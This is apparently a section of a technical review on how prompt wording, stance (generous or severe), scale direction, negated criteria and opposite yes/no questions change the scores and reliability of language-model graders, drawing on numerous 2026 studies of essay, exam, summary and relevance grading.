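Scores can change without becoming less accurate. Describing the scores from 5 down to 1 raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on this benchmark from 0.57 to 0.58. Some scores might also have changed if the team had run the same prompt twice, but the study did not test this.

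Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether graders gave the same scores when the scale was reversed so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the reversed scores back and checked how often they matched the originals. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90% of the time with an unchanged prompt, but 65% after the reversal. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Across seven graders and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points beyond ordinary variation in 30 of the 35 grader-benchmark pairs.

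An easy mistake is to have the severe prompt rate the seriousness of the faults, with 5 as the worst, and flip the scores afterwards. The two prompts would then differ in the direction of the scale as well as in stance, and part of the gap between their scores would come from the numbering.

Reference answers have a stronger effect than order or labels. When Li, Dou and colleagues supplied a reference answer worth between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to anchor on it, giving scores close to the reference's own. A full-mark reference did not have this effect, and it gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. If a pair of prompts uses a reference answer, both should include the same full-mark one. Both should also use the same worked examples, since a set made up mostly of acceptances can make a grader lenient even without a generous instruction.

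### Faults that cost points

Some severe prompts replace the overall judgment with a list of faults, each of which costs points. An early example is GEMBA-MQM, a 2023 method in which GPT-4 marks the errors in a translation and sorts them by severity. With the weights commonly used for such lists, a minor error costs 1 point and a major error costs 5:

score = maximum − (1 × minor errors) − (5 × major errors)

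A reader can check each deduction more easily than a bare score of 2 out of 5. But the total depends heavily on the weights. Five misplaced commas lose as many points as one sentence with its meaning reversed. Long texts also lose more points than short ones of the same quality, unless the developer divides by length. At one minor error every 200 words, a 2,000-word essay loses 10 points and a 400-word essay loses 2.

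*SoK* (2026), a survey of grading for open-text legal answers, warns that human examiners disagree about deductions and that a deduction is itself a grading decision. It recommends defining the most serious errors in advance, and using code to convert points into grades because models add points up incorrectly.

Counting good points as well as bad ones does not solve the problem by itself. In the peer-review study by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned samples of human reviews into checklists of what reviewers praise and criticize. The graders either used a checklist as loose guidance or added a point for each good item and subtracted one for each bad item. In the second case, the total was then rescaled to 1–10. Counting points produced a larger error than loose guidance for every model and every checklist, typically by about one point. With one checklist, DeepSeek-R1-32B's error rose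 from 3.06 to 4.26.

Much of that error probably comes from scores that are too high or too low overall, rather than from failure to tell better papers from worse ones. Human averages for ICLR papers had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in Bonifazi and colleagues' sample, so giving every paper the average score would produce an error of roughly 1.3. Errors of 3 or 4 points would be hard to produce without scoring most papers too high or too low, and the rescaling formula may have made this worse. Correcting the overall level of the scores might remove much of the error, but the study doesn't report the correlations needed to check this.

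Many rubrics give positive points for what an answer should contain and negative points for faults. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, argues for including both kinds of item, because positive items alone would credit the correct parts of an answer and ignore the harm done by the incorrect parts.

Negative items are easy to misread. If the item is "Is overly verbose" and the answer is concise, the grader should mark the item as not met, even though the answer is good. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reprints the grading prompt for HealthBench, a benchmark that scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and that prompt includes a warning about this mistake. *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of rubrics, explains the verbosity example in its grading prompt. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains the point over several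 paragraphs and then states whether the current item is negative. The warnings suggest that designers had seen graders make this mistake, but they don't show how often it happens.

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) measured a closely related mistake. They wrote 12 rules for helpers in emotional-support conversations, each as a plain requirement and as a negation with the same meaning. Six low-cost models gave the two wordings different verdicts in 12% of cases with English rules and 14% with Korean ones. In one case, the rule was that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counselor had summarized, then marked the rule as violated. The study has no human labels, but when the two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong.

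Stronger models seem to handle negation better. In a set of short test dialogues, Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, never changed its verdict between the two English wordings and changed it in 3.5% of cases in Korean. It also returned no verdict in many cases, so these figures may overstate its consistency.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and found that the grader's verdict flipped in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. This is weaker evidence about negation than it appears, because the grader was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that changed its verdict in only 38% of cases when the criterion stayed the same and a bad answer replaced a good one. The correct verdict also doesn't always flip, since an answer that never mentions a drug satisfies neither "recommends the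 drug" nor "advises against the drug".

Misreadings both lower the level of the scores and compress them. Suppose a rubric has N possible faults worth one point each, an essay has n of them, and the grader inverts a share e of its verdicts at random. Then

expected deduction = n(1 − e) + (N − n)e = Ne + n(1 − 2e).

If the grader inverts 10% of its verdicts on ten possible faults, a flawless essay loses 1 point and an essay with every fault loses 9 instead of 10. A developer can reduce the risk of inverted verdicts by stating each fault plainly ("The essay makes a claim without evidence"), naming the output field "fault present" instead of "criterion met", and having code do the subtraction.

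Clearer rubric items can make graders more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the rubric items on which five graders disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose by 0.07, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. A developer who rewords a pair of prompts until its verdicts are stable still has to compare those verdicts with human scores.

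### Weighing both sides in one prompt

A single prompt can also have the grader consider the evidence for and against an output before scoring it. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, included such a prompt in a test of 27 designs. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each used all 27 to mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays, about 50 from each of three UK universities. The marks were percentages. The designs combined three components, each with three settings:

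- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Calibration:** nothing, the usual distribution of grades (for example, that about 25% of essays receive a First, the top grade), or the distribution plus a warning that language models compress scores towards the average.
- **Strategy:** score directly, judge the content, evidence and clarity separately before giving an overall mark, or choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, and then pick a mark within it.

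The component that mattered most depended on the model. Strategy explained the largest share of the variation in error between prompts for GPT-5.4 (35%) and Claude (32%), though calibration also mattered for Claude (24%). For Gemini, the choice of criteria explained the largest share (57%). These figures are rough because there were only 27 prompts per model. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 35% runs from 8% to 60%.

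The best and worst combinations also varied between universities. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage marks, and the last column gives the error from awarding every essay the average mark.

| University | Best combination | Error | Worst combination | Error | Average mark for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini: full rubric, distribution and warning, direct | 5.8 | Claude: no rubric, no calibration, direct | 10.9 | 7.0 |
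| B | GPT-5.4: full rubric, no calibration, for and against | 9.7 | Gemini: full rubric, distribution, direct | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| C | Gemini: no rubric, distribution and warning, direct | 6.4 | Claude: no rubric, no calibration, separate judgments | 10.2 | 7.0 |

The worst combinations of model and prompt did worse than a grader that never read the essays. The best combination at one university included weighing evidence for and against, while the best at the other two used direct scoring. But these are the best and worst of 81 combinations, picked using the same 50 or so essays used to measure their errors, so the real differences are probably smaller. Corsi and colleagues set aside another 611 essays for a later test. They report how much strategy affected the error, but not which strategy did best on average.

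They did not test a generous and severe pair, so their results don't show whether a pair works better than a for-and-against prompt. With a pair, the grader looks for strengths and faults in separate calls, and comparing the two scores shows how much the score depends on the stance. A for-and-against prompt asks for both in one call, so the grader can weigh them against each other. It is a better baseline for a pair than a bare neutral prompt because it also tells the grader to look at both sides.

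## How far generous and severe instructions move the scores

If a generous or severe prompt only shifts a grader's average score, adding a constant to the neutral prompt's scores would have the same effect. The main question is therefore whether the prompt also improves the grader's judgement. Testing this requires human scores, a neutral prompt for comparison, and separate measures of error and ranking.

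### Korean essays and news summaries

*Beyond Consensus*, the study behind the Korean essay prompts, has all of these. It mainly studies what happens when a strict and a lenient grader discuss their scores, but it also reports results for each prompt alone. In those runs, six models (GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5) scored 600 essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5, with one call per text. The human reference was the average of two raters for the essays and three for the summaries.

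In the table, error is the root-mean-square distance from the human reference. Rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 when the grader and the human raters rank the texts identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. All figures are averages over the six models.

| | Essays: mean | Error | Rank correlation | Summaries: mean | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
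| Neutral prompt | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Severe prompt | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Generous prompt | 3.57 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |

The severe prompt raised the error by half on essays and by 30% on summaries. The generous prompt lowered it by 10% on essays and 27% on summaries. Neither prompt improved rank correlation. The severe prompt lowered it slightly, but the drops could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54 for essays and 0.21 for summaries). The generous prompt lowered it more, but the study reports no significance test for those drops.

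On both tasks, the prompt with the smallest error was also the worst at ranking. The team suspects that the smaller error is a "calibration artifact", and the high human scores could explain it. People gave the summaries an average of 4.29 out of 5, so a grader that gives nearly everything a 4 or 5 will usually be close to the human score, whether or not it notices which summaries are better. Both generous prompts also set a minimum score of 3, which rules out many large errors.

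### Measured from people or from the neutral prompt

According to the study, the severe prompt shifted scores by −0.754 on essays and −0.613 on summaries, while the generous prompt shifted them by only +0.086 and −0.057. The team concludes that the generous effect is about a tenth as large as the severe one. But these are distances from the human average, not from the neutral grader. On summaries, for instance, the severe mean of 3.672 minus the human mean of 4.285 gives exactly −0.613. Taking the neutral prompt as the baseline changes the picture:

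| Baseline | Essays, severe | Essays, generous | Summaries, severe | Summaries, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | −0.754 | +0.086 | −0.613 | −0.057 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.612 | +0.227 | −0.263 | +0.293 |

The severe prompt moved essay scores 2.7 times as far as the generous prompt did, but it moved summary scores slightly less than the generous prompt did. The generous prompt looked weak because graders given a neutral prompt already scored more harshly than people, so most of the increase it produced only brought their scores closer to human scores.

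The word "strict" in the neutral summary prompt also distorts the comparison, because a truly neutral prompt would probably have given higher scores. The severe effect would then be more negative than −0.263 and the generous effect smaller than +0.293, but nobody has measured by how much.

These shifts of 6% to 15% of the distance from 1 to 5 are large by the standards of human marking. On another collection of essays, Sunkavalli found that two trained raters' average scores differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range.

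The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On essays, the severe prompt more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's error, from 0.518 to 1.199, but raised the smallest Gemma model's error only from 0.599 to 0.622. Under the severe prompt, rank correlation rose for three of the six models on essays and for two on summaries. The study doesn't report results by model for the generous prompt.

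### Marks on two university exams

Most of those models were small. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested stance on a wider range, including several leading commercial models. They used a computer vision exam worth 35 marks, taken by 570 students, and a machine learning exam worth about 65 marks, taken by 1,038. Two people had marked every student's work, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks on the first exam and 5.13 on the second. A grader's error here is the average number of marks between its total and the mean of the two human totals.

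The neutral prompt again leaned towards severity, since it described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The severe prompt described the model as a harsh teaching assistant and instructed it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and no partial credit for a task that doesn't run correctly. The table shows the errors of commercial models under the generous, neutral and severe prompts.

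| Exam | Model | Generous | Neutral | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Computer vision | GPT-5.5 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Computer vision | GPT-5.4 | 2.69 | 4.69 | 6.90 |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.4 | 8.30 | 4.30 | 5.11 |
| Machine learning | Gemini Flash-Lite | 17.86 | 7.53 | 9.02 |

A stance that corrects a model's marks on one exam may not do so on another. On the computer vision exam, GPT-5.4's marks were 4.45 too low on average under the neutral prompt, and the generous prompt cancelled much of that error. On the machine learning exam, the generous prompt left its marks 7.94 too high. Generosity can also be a stronger instruction than severity. Flash-Lite's average mark on the computer vision exam was 1.78 too low under the neutral prompt, 5.44 too low under the severe one and 4.01 too high under the generous one, so generosity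 moved it by 5.8 marks and severity by 3.7.

The scores of many open-weight models moved much further. On the computer vision exam, the severe prompt raised the error of 14 of 17 models to 8 marks or more, about three times the disagreement between the human markers. Three of them gave nearly every student zero. Model size did not predict how large the error would be.

To find the cause, the team started with a prompt that had only the "harsh" description and added the two rules, separately and together. An error of about 26 in this table means the model gave everyone zero.

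| Model | Neutral | "Harsh" only | With minimum-score rule | With no-partial-credit rule | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |

The word "harsh" alone added less than two marks of error. Replacing it with "fair" while keeping both rules left Mistral-Small's error at 25.05. Two milder severe prompts, which asked for rigour or exactness without either rule, each pushed only two of 13 open-weight models past the 8-mark line. The two rules, like Bonifazi and colleagues' order to recommend rejection, dictate an outcome more than they direct attention to faults, which is a good reason to leave them out of a severe prompt.

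The written comments did not always match the marks. Both human markers gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first question. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B awarded the same answer points adding up to 10 in its comments but entered a score of 0. In two runs that the team checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeros came with comments that included partial credit. The team first suspected a conflict between the no-partial-credit rule and the list of marks available for each step. But removing that list made the scores worse in all five models tested, so the cause is still unknown.

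On the machine learning exam, the same severe prompt made ten of the 17 open-weight models grade worse and seven grade better. Under the neutral prompt, 15 had marked too generously, and the more generous a model had been, the more the severe prompt tended to help it (r = −0.73, leaving out one model that gave only zeros). The seven improvements are weak evidence of better judgement, because the severe prompt was offsetting the models' existing leniency.

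Flash-Lite's rankings also barely changed under the severe prompt. On the computer vision exam, its error rose from 3.34 to 5.75, but its rank correlation with the human totals only fell from 0.84 to 0.83. On the other exam, the correlation stayed at 0.88. The ranking is lost, however, if a model gives everyone zero.

Training can remove most of this sensitivity. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers from both exams. Afterwards, three differently worded severe prompts raised the error by at most 0.32 marks. This stability is useful in an ordinary grader, but it would make a prompt pair nearly useless because the model would give almost the same scores under both prompts.

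### "Harsh but fair"

People often ask for severity because a grader gives everything high marks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton describes a test that began for this reason. Four models classified the sentiment of texts, and one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, also served as the grader. It rated a sample of 400 outputs from each model on nine criteria, using a five-level scale. Overton then added three lines telling the grader to be harsh but fair. The original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so the test compared a critical prompt with a harsher one.

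Averaged over all models and criteria, the ratings fell by only 0.18 points. Most criteria moved by a quarter of a point or less, and relevance stayed at about 5.00 throughout. Coherence fell more, by 0.39 to 0.53 points for three models and from 4.86 to 3.63 for GPT-OSS, which was grading its own work. A single stance can therefore change how the criteria score relative to one another as well as the overall level. Anyone who averages criteria into one score should check each of them separately.

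Overton reports that the harsh ratings were more widely spread and takes this as a sign of sharper distinctions. Random harshness would also widen the spread, and Overton had no human scores to check which explanation was right.

The models' averages give some reason for doubt. Across the nine criteria, GPT-OSS ranked second of the four models under the original prompt but last under the harsh one, below Gemma 3, which Overton had included as a weak performer. The drop in its coherence score explains the whole change in ranking. Either the harsh prompt exposed a real weakness in GPT-OSS's explanations or the grader scored them too low, and people reading a few dozen of them would probably have settled which.

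### When the grader has the right answer

Stance affects scores much less when the prompt supplies a reference answer and the grader only has to compare. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models classified answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. Five graders then repeated the task under six personas, including a highly critical academic reviewer and a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. Each grader gave 64,824 verdicts per persona. The table shows the accuracy of four set-ups. For a short verdict, the grader had at most ten tokens, enough for one word.

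| Grader | No persona | Severe | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, short verdict | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4, short verdict | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short verdict | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, after reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |

Across all six personas, accuracy varied by only 0.08 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 for Phi-4, the two best graders. The task explains much of this, since a final answer either matches the reference or doesn't, which leaves no room for partial credit. The personas still swayed the weaker graders. Laddha and colleagues think that Llama-3.1-8B, when told to be supportive, began accepting wrong answers because the attempt was reasonable.

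Accuracy alone could hide a grader becoming stricter or more lenient. With the longer prompts that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, wrong acceptances fell and wrong rejections rose, but accuracy barely changed. Laddha and colleagues report only overall accuracy for their personas. However, changes in the two kinds of error are unlikely to have almost cancelled out under all six personas, so Qwen3-14B's verdicts probably did stay much the same.

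Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably make a grader less sensitive to generous or severe instructions. It widened Phi-4-mini's range across the personas from about 1 percentage point to nearly 12, but in the exam study it cut Flash-Lite's error under the severe prompt from 5.75 marks to 3.73.

*Persona Matters* (2026) found a similar difference between kinds of task when it gave graders personas by altering the models' internal activations instead of their prompts. Graders with a "good" or "optimistic" persona tended to be lenient, and those with an "evil" one harsh. The personas had little effect on scores for factual science questions with tight rubrics, but much more on scores for language-arts questions that called for interpretation. The shifts were also about six times as large for gpt-oss-20b as for the Qwen models.

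### The operating-point account

In the exam results, severity helped models that had been too lenient and harmed most of the others. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, turn this idea into a formula. Let Δ be the neutral grader's leniency, its average score minus people's, and let D be the change in its average when the wording changes. Then

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

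is the change in the distance between the grader's average and people's. If A is negative, the new wording has brought the two averages closer, and agreement with people should rise. If A is positive, agreement should fall.

One of their graders, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a Δ of +0.543 on a scale from 0 to 3. Suppose a new wording lowers its average by 0.3. Then A = |0.243| − 0.543 = −0.3, and agreement should improve. If the wording lowers the average by 1.3, then A = |−0.757| − 0.543 = +0.214, and agreement should get worse. The break-even point is a drop of 1.086, twice the original leniency, because a larger drop puts the grader's average further below people's scores than it was above them before.

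Zhang and Li varied how polite the prompt was, not how generous or severe it told the grader to be. Eight models scored how relevant 3,498 text passages were to search queries. The rubric stayed the same, while the wording around it ranged from rude to deferential in five levels, with three phrasings of each. Both the rudest and the most deferential wording made DeepSeek stricter and raised its agreement with people (weighted Cohen's kappa) from 0.430 to about 0.48. Most of the other models changed little.

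With one reasoning model left out, A and the change in agreement had a rank correlation of −0.683 (p = 0.019), in the direction the account predicts. To avoid using the same scores for both numbers, Zhang and Li calculated A on one half of the queries and the change in agreement on the other half, then swapped the halves. The evidence is still correlational, and the rude wordings also discouraged explanations, so politeness was not the only thing that varied. Wording can also matter for no visible reason. One deferential phrasing cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, while two others rated equally polite did not.

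Politeness had much less effect on the quality of the rankings. Average NDCG@10, a standard measure of the top ten results that runs from 0 to 1, never changed by more than 0.011. The order did change, and Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings, fell as low as 0.743 between the neutral ranking and another. It is hard to say how much of that reordering came from the wording without a tau for two runs of the neutral prompt.

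The same formula can be applied to the essay and summary graders in *Beyond Consensus*, which did vary stance:

| Task and stance | Δ | D | A | Change in error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, generous | −0.350 | +0.293 | −0.293 | −0.184 | −0.041 |
| Essays, generous | −0.141 | +0.227 | −0.055 | −0.062 | −0.026 |
| Summaries, severe | −0.350 | −0.263 | +0.263 | +0.202 | −0.011 |
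| Essays, severe | −0.141 | −0.612 | +0.612 | +0.329 | −0.005 |

The error falls where A is negative and rises where A is positive, and the change is larger where A is larger in magnitude. This is partly arithmetic, because a gap between the averages is one component of the error. The rank correlations in the last column are more informative. None of them went up, though at least one should have if stance had improved judgement.

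A uniform rise in scores may not explain all of the drop in error under the generous prompt. On summaries, that prompt cut the error from 0.682 to 0.498. If all six neutral graders had been too harsh by the same 0.350 points, adding 0.350 to their scores would have cut it only to about 0.59. But the graders did not share one bias. GPT-4o-mini's neutral error on summaries was 1.093, while the largest Gemma model's was 0.414. Adding a separate constant to each model's scores would have brought the error below 0.59, so a fair test of a generous or severe prompt should compare it with neutral scores corrected in this way.

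A shift in level also does not reduce scale compression. On the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1000, Sunkavalli's graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Noise in the human scores accounts for some of that pattern. Adding 77 points to every score would make the two errors equal in size, with the weakest essays 139 points too high and the strongest 139 too low. To reduce the compression, a stance would have to move weak and strong essays by different amounts, which can't be checked by comparing only the overall average score before and after.

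## Asking whether the output is good and whether it is bad

Unlike a gap between a generous and a severe score, contradictory answers to logically opposite questions show that a grader has made a mistake. If it answers yes to both "Is this reply toxic?" and "Is this reply non-toxic?", or no to both, one answer must be wrong, and we can tell without labeling the reply.

### Four tasks asked both ways

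Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, ran this test on 14 graders: four OpenAI models, four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models. One of their tasks concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something prohibited.

| Task | Items | Question | Opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is it not truthful? |
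| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide actionable, concrete guidance? | Did it avoid such guidance? |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is it non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is it incorrect? |

Within each task, the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The grader had to think step by step, write a one-sentence rationale and answer yes or no.

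Let y be the share of items on which a grader says yes to both questions, and n the share on which it says no to both. Then

inconsistency = y + n

acquiescence = (share of all answers that are yes) − ½ = (y − n)/2.

The second formula works because a consistent pair always contains one yes and one no, whether the item is good or bad. Only contradictory pairs can move the share of yes answers away from a half. A positive result means the grader is biased towards yes, and a negative one means it is biased towards no.

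In the table, the first two figures are from the study, and the last two follow from the formulas. They don't add up exactly to the inconsistency figure because that figure weights the four tasks equally, while acquiescence gives larger tasks more weight.

| Grader | Inconsistency | Acquiescence (points) | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.69% | −0.83 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
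| GPT-5 | 5.77% | −1.38 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.89% | +2.41 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.69% | +2.18 | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.51% | −18.22 | 11.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.29% | +0.19 | 31.9% | 31.5% |

GPT-5-mini was the most consistent of the 14 models and Llama 3.2 1B the least. All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models split evenly. These leanings are small compared with the inconsistency, and the smallest Llama model's leaning is too close to zero to be meaningful. But GPT-5 answered no to both questions almost four times as often as it answered yes to both.

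Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 70.9% of the toxicity pairs, compared with 5.7% for the 7B version.

### Three causes of a contradiction

Suppose three graders each judge the same 100 replies, half of them toxic, and each gives contradictory answers on 18. The first answers yes to both questions whenever it is unsure, and the second answers no to both. The third favors neither answer but gets each question wrong at random 10% of the time.

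| Grader | Yes only to "toxic" | Yes only to "non-toxic" | Yes to both | No to both | Acquiescence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards yes | 41 | 41 | 18 | 0 | +9 |
| Leans towards no | 41 | 41 | 0 | 18 | −9 |
| Random errors | 41 | 41 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Inconsistency is 18% for all three graders, so we need the acquiescence score to tell them apart. The first grader calls 59 replies toxic, but a perfect grader would do the same if 59 were toxic, so one question alone can't reveal a tendency to say yes. The second question reveals it, because the grader also calls 59 replies non-toxic.

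A grader that ignores the "non-" in "non-toxic" can look just like the third one. It answers yes to both questions about a toxic reply and no to both about a harmless one, so the two kinds of contradiction are equally common when half the replies are toxic. Repeating the same question distinguishes a misread word from random errors, because the misreading tends to produce the same answer each time, while random errors change from run to run.

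Hwang and colleagues ran this check on GPT-5-mini. Three identical runs disagreed on only 0.8% of items, so random variation explains little of its 5.69% inconsistency.

The answer can be very different for longer outputs. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, asked eight models pairs of medical questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", with the same trial summaries each time. Another model then judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed. Answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, and two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time. Comparing the two rates shows that about 24 of the 28 points of disagreement appear without any change of wording, so they shouldn't be attributed to it.

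Inconsistency also sets a minimum on a grader's error rate. When a grader contradicts itself, exactly one of its two answers is wrong, so its error rate over both questions is at least half its inconsistency. For Llama 3.2 1B, that minimum is 33%. Inconsistency doesn't set a maximum, because a grader can get both answers wrong without contradicting itself.

### Cancelling a tendency to say yes

With yes/no answers, the simplest way to combine a pair is to accept a verdict only when the two answers are consistent. In the example, the first grader would then decide 82 replies and leave 18 for a person or another check. The third grader would also leave 18 undecided, but it would give only one wrong verdict, compared with about ten when asked a single question.

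If the model's probabilities are available, the leaning can be removed without leaving replies undecided. The principle is the one behind balanced questionnaires for people. Let yes₁ and no₁ be the probabilities of each answer to "Is this toxic?", and yes₂ and no₂ those for "Is this non-toxic?". Then

odds of toxic = √(yes₁/no₁ × no₂/yes₂).

Suppose the grader gives an 80% chance of "yes" when asked whether a reply is toxic, and 60% when asked whether it is non-toxic. The odds of "yes" to the first question are 4, and the odds of "no" to the second are 0.667. Their geometric mean is √(4 × 0.667) ≈ 1.63, which corresponds to a 62% chance that the reply is toxic. A bias toward "yes" that multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same constant on both questions cancels out, because it raises the first number and lowers the second by the same factor.

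*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception in language models, uses a similar geometric mean of results from original and reversed questions to remove a preference for either word. The correction works only if the preference is equally strong for both questions. It does not fix errors from misreading a negation, and it is one of several ways to combine two results.

### Why a contradiction can be hard to interpret

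*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "yes" is a verdict, a particular word and often the option printed first. A grader may favor any of the three, and a single flipped question can't show which. Evaluators can find out by varying the three separately, for example by swapping the order of the options while keeping the question the same, and by using several phrasings of each question.

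The choice of baseline matters too. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun concludes that models answering in English lean towards "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Given a neutral choice between two options, Llama 3.1 8B accepted the statement 2,915 times and rejected it 479 times. Asked "Do you disagree?", it answered "no" 1,390 times, which Braun counts as a 190% increase over the 479 rejections. But answering "no" to that question accepts the statement, so the 1,390 should be compared with the 2,915 acceptances, and it is less than half the number that consistency required. By this standard, all five models answered "no" too rarely.

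Treating "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" as an opposite pair leads to the same conclusion. By the acquiescence formula, four of the models lean towards yes by 10 to 15 points, while GPT-4o scores −0.9. Misreading the question may explain part of this lean. Most of the statements should have been accepted, so a model that overlooked the "dis-" would say yes to both questions more often than no to both.

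Small and older models often have trouble with reversed questions, even in pairwise comparisons. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to compare summaries for coherence, then reversed the relation in the question. The share of judgements that reversed correctly ranged from 48.9% for Llama 3 8B to 84.9% for DeepSeek's chat model. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's share to 61.2% but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 84.0% to 40.3%.

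Some negative questions are also ambiguous. The benchmark behind the earlier courts example includes items such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", where a yes confirms the negative. "Is this sentence grammatically incorrect?" is a safer opposite than a statement ending in "correct?". Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) found in *Framing QA* that nine open models got 52% to 61% of their yes/no questions right. Scores fell to between 1.0% and 8.3% when a model had to correctly answer every wording about the right option and one wrong option. That standard covers roughly 30 questions per case, some with misleading premises, so it is much harder to meet than consistency on one clean pair.

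When a quality comes in degrees, an output can be neither good nor bad. Suppose that 30 of 100 essays are mediocre. For those 30, the correct answer to both "Is this essay good?" and "Is this essay bad?" is no, so the formulas would give even a perfect grader an inconsistency of 30% and an acquiescence of −15 points. To make the questions true opposites, the developer has to set one threshold and ask about both sides of it, as in "Does this essay deserve at least a 3?" and "Does this essay deserve less than a 3?"

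The same difficulty may explain some of the contradictions in jailbreak detection, where GPT-5 was inconsistent on 10.67% of pairs, compared with 2.1% for toxicity. One response described a video game that glorified violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered yes and cited specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, because the description was high-level and generic. Guidance can be more or less concrete, so the contradiction is a good reason to send the response to a person or define the threshold more precisely.

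### Graders that expect good or bad work

Some prompts suggest the answer instead of asking an opposite question. Their effect is easiest to measure on items known to be sound or faulty, because missed faults and false alarms can then be counted separately.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for security vulnerabilities in 435 faulty pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. In some prompts, they told the model that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable. In others, they asked it either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations. As the team notes, those two tasks aren't logically equivalent, which makes them closer to a generous and severe pair than to opposite questions. Each cell below gives the share of faults missed, then the share of harmless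 code flagged.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27% / 63% | 10% / 86% | 48% / 49% |
| "Marked safe" | 39% / 51% | 10% / 89% | 72% / 23% |
| "Marked vulnerable" | 11% / 84% | 19% / 78% | 31% / 68% |
| Verify compliance | 24% / 68% | 17% / 79% | 62% / 38% |
| Identify violations | 8% / 92% | 6% / 93% | 32% / 64% |

Asking for violations caught more faults with all three models, but it also produced more false alarms. Claude and Llama followed the earlier verdicts, but GPT-5.2 missed more faults when the prompt said the code was vulnerable.

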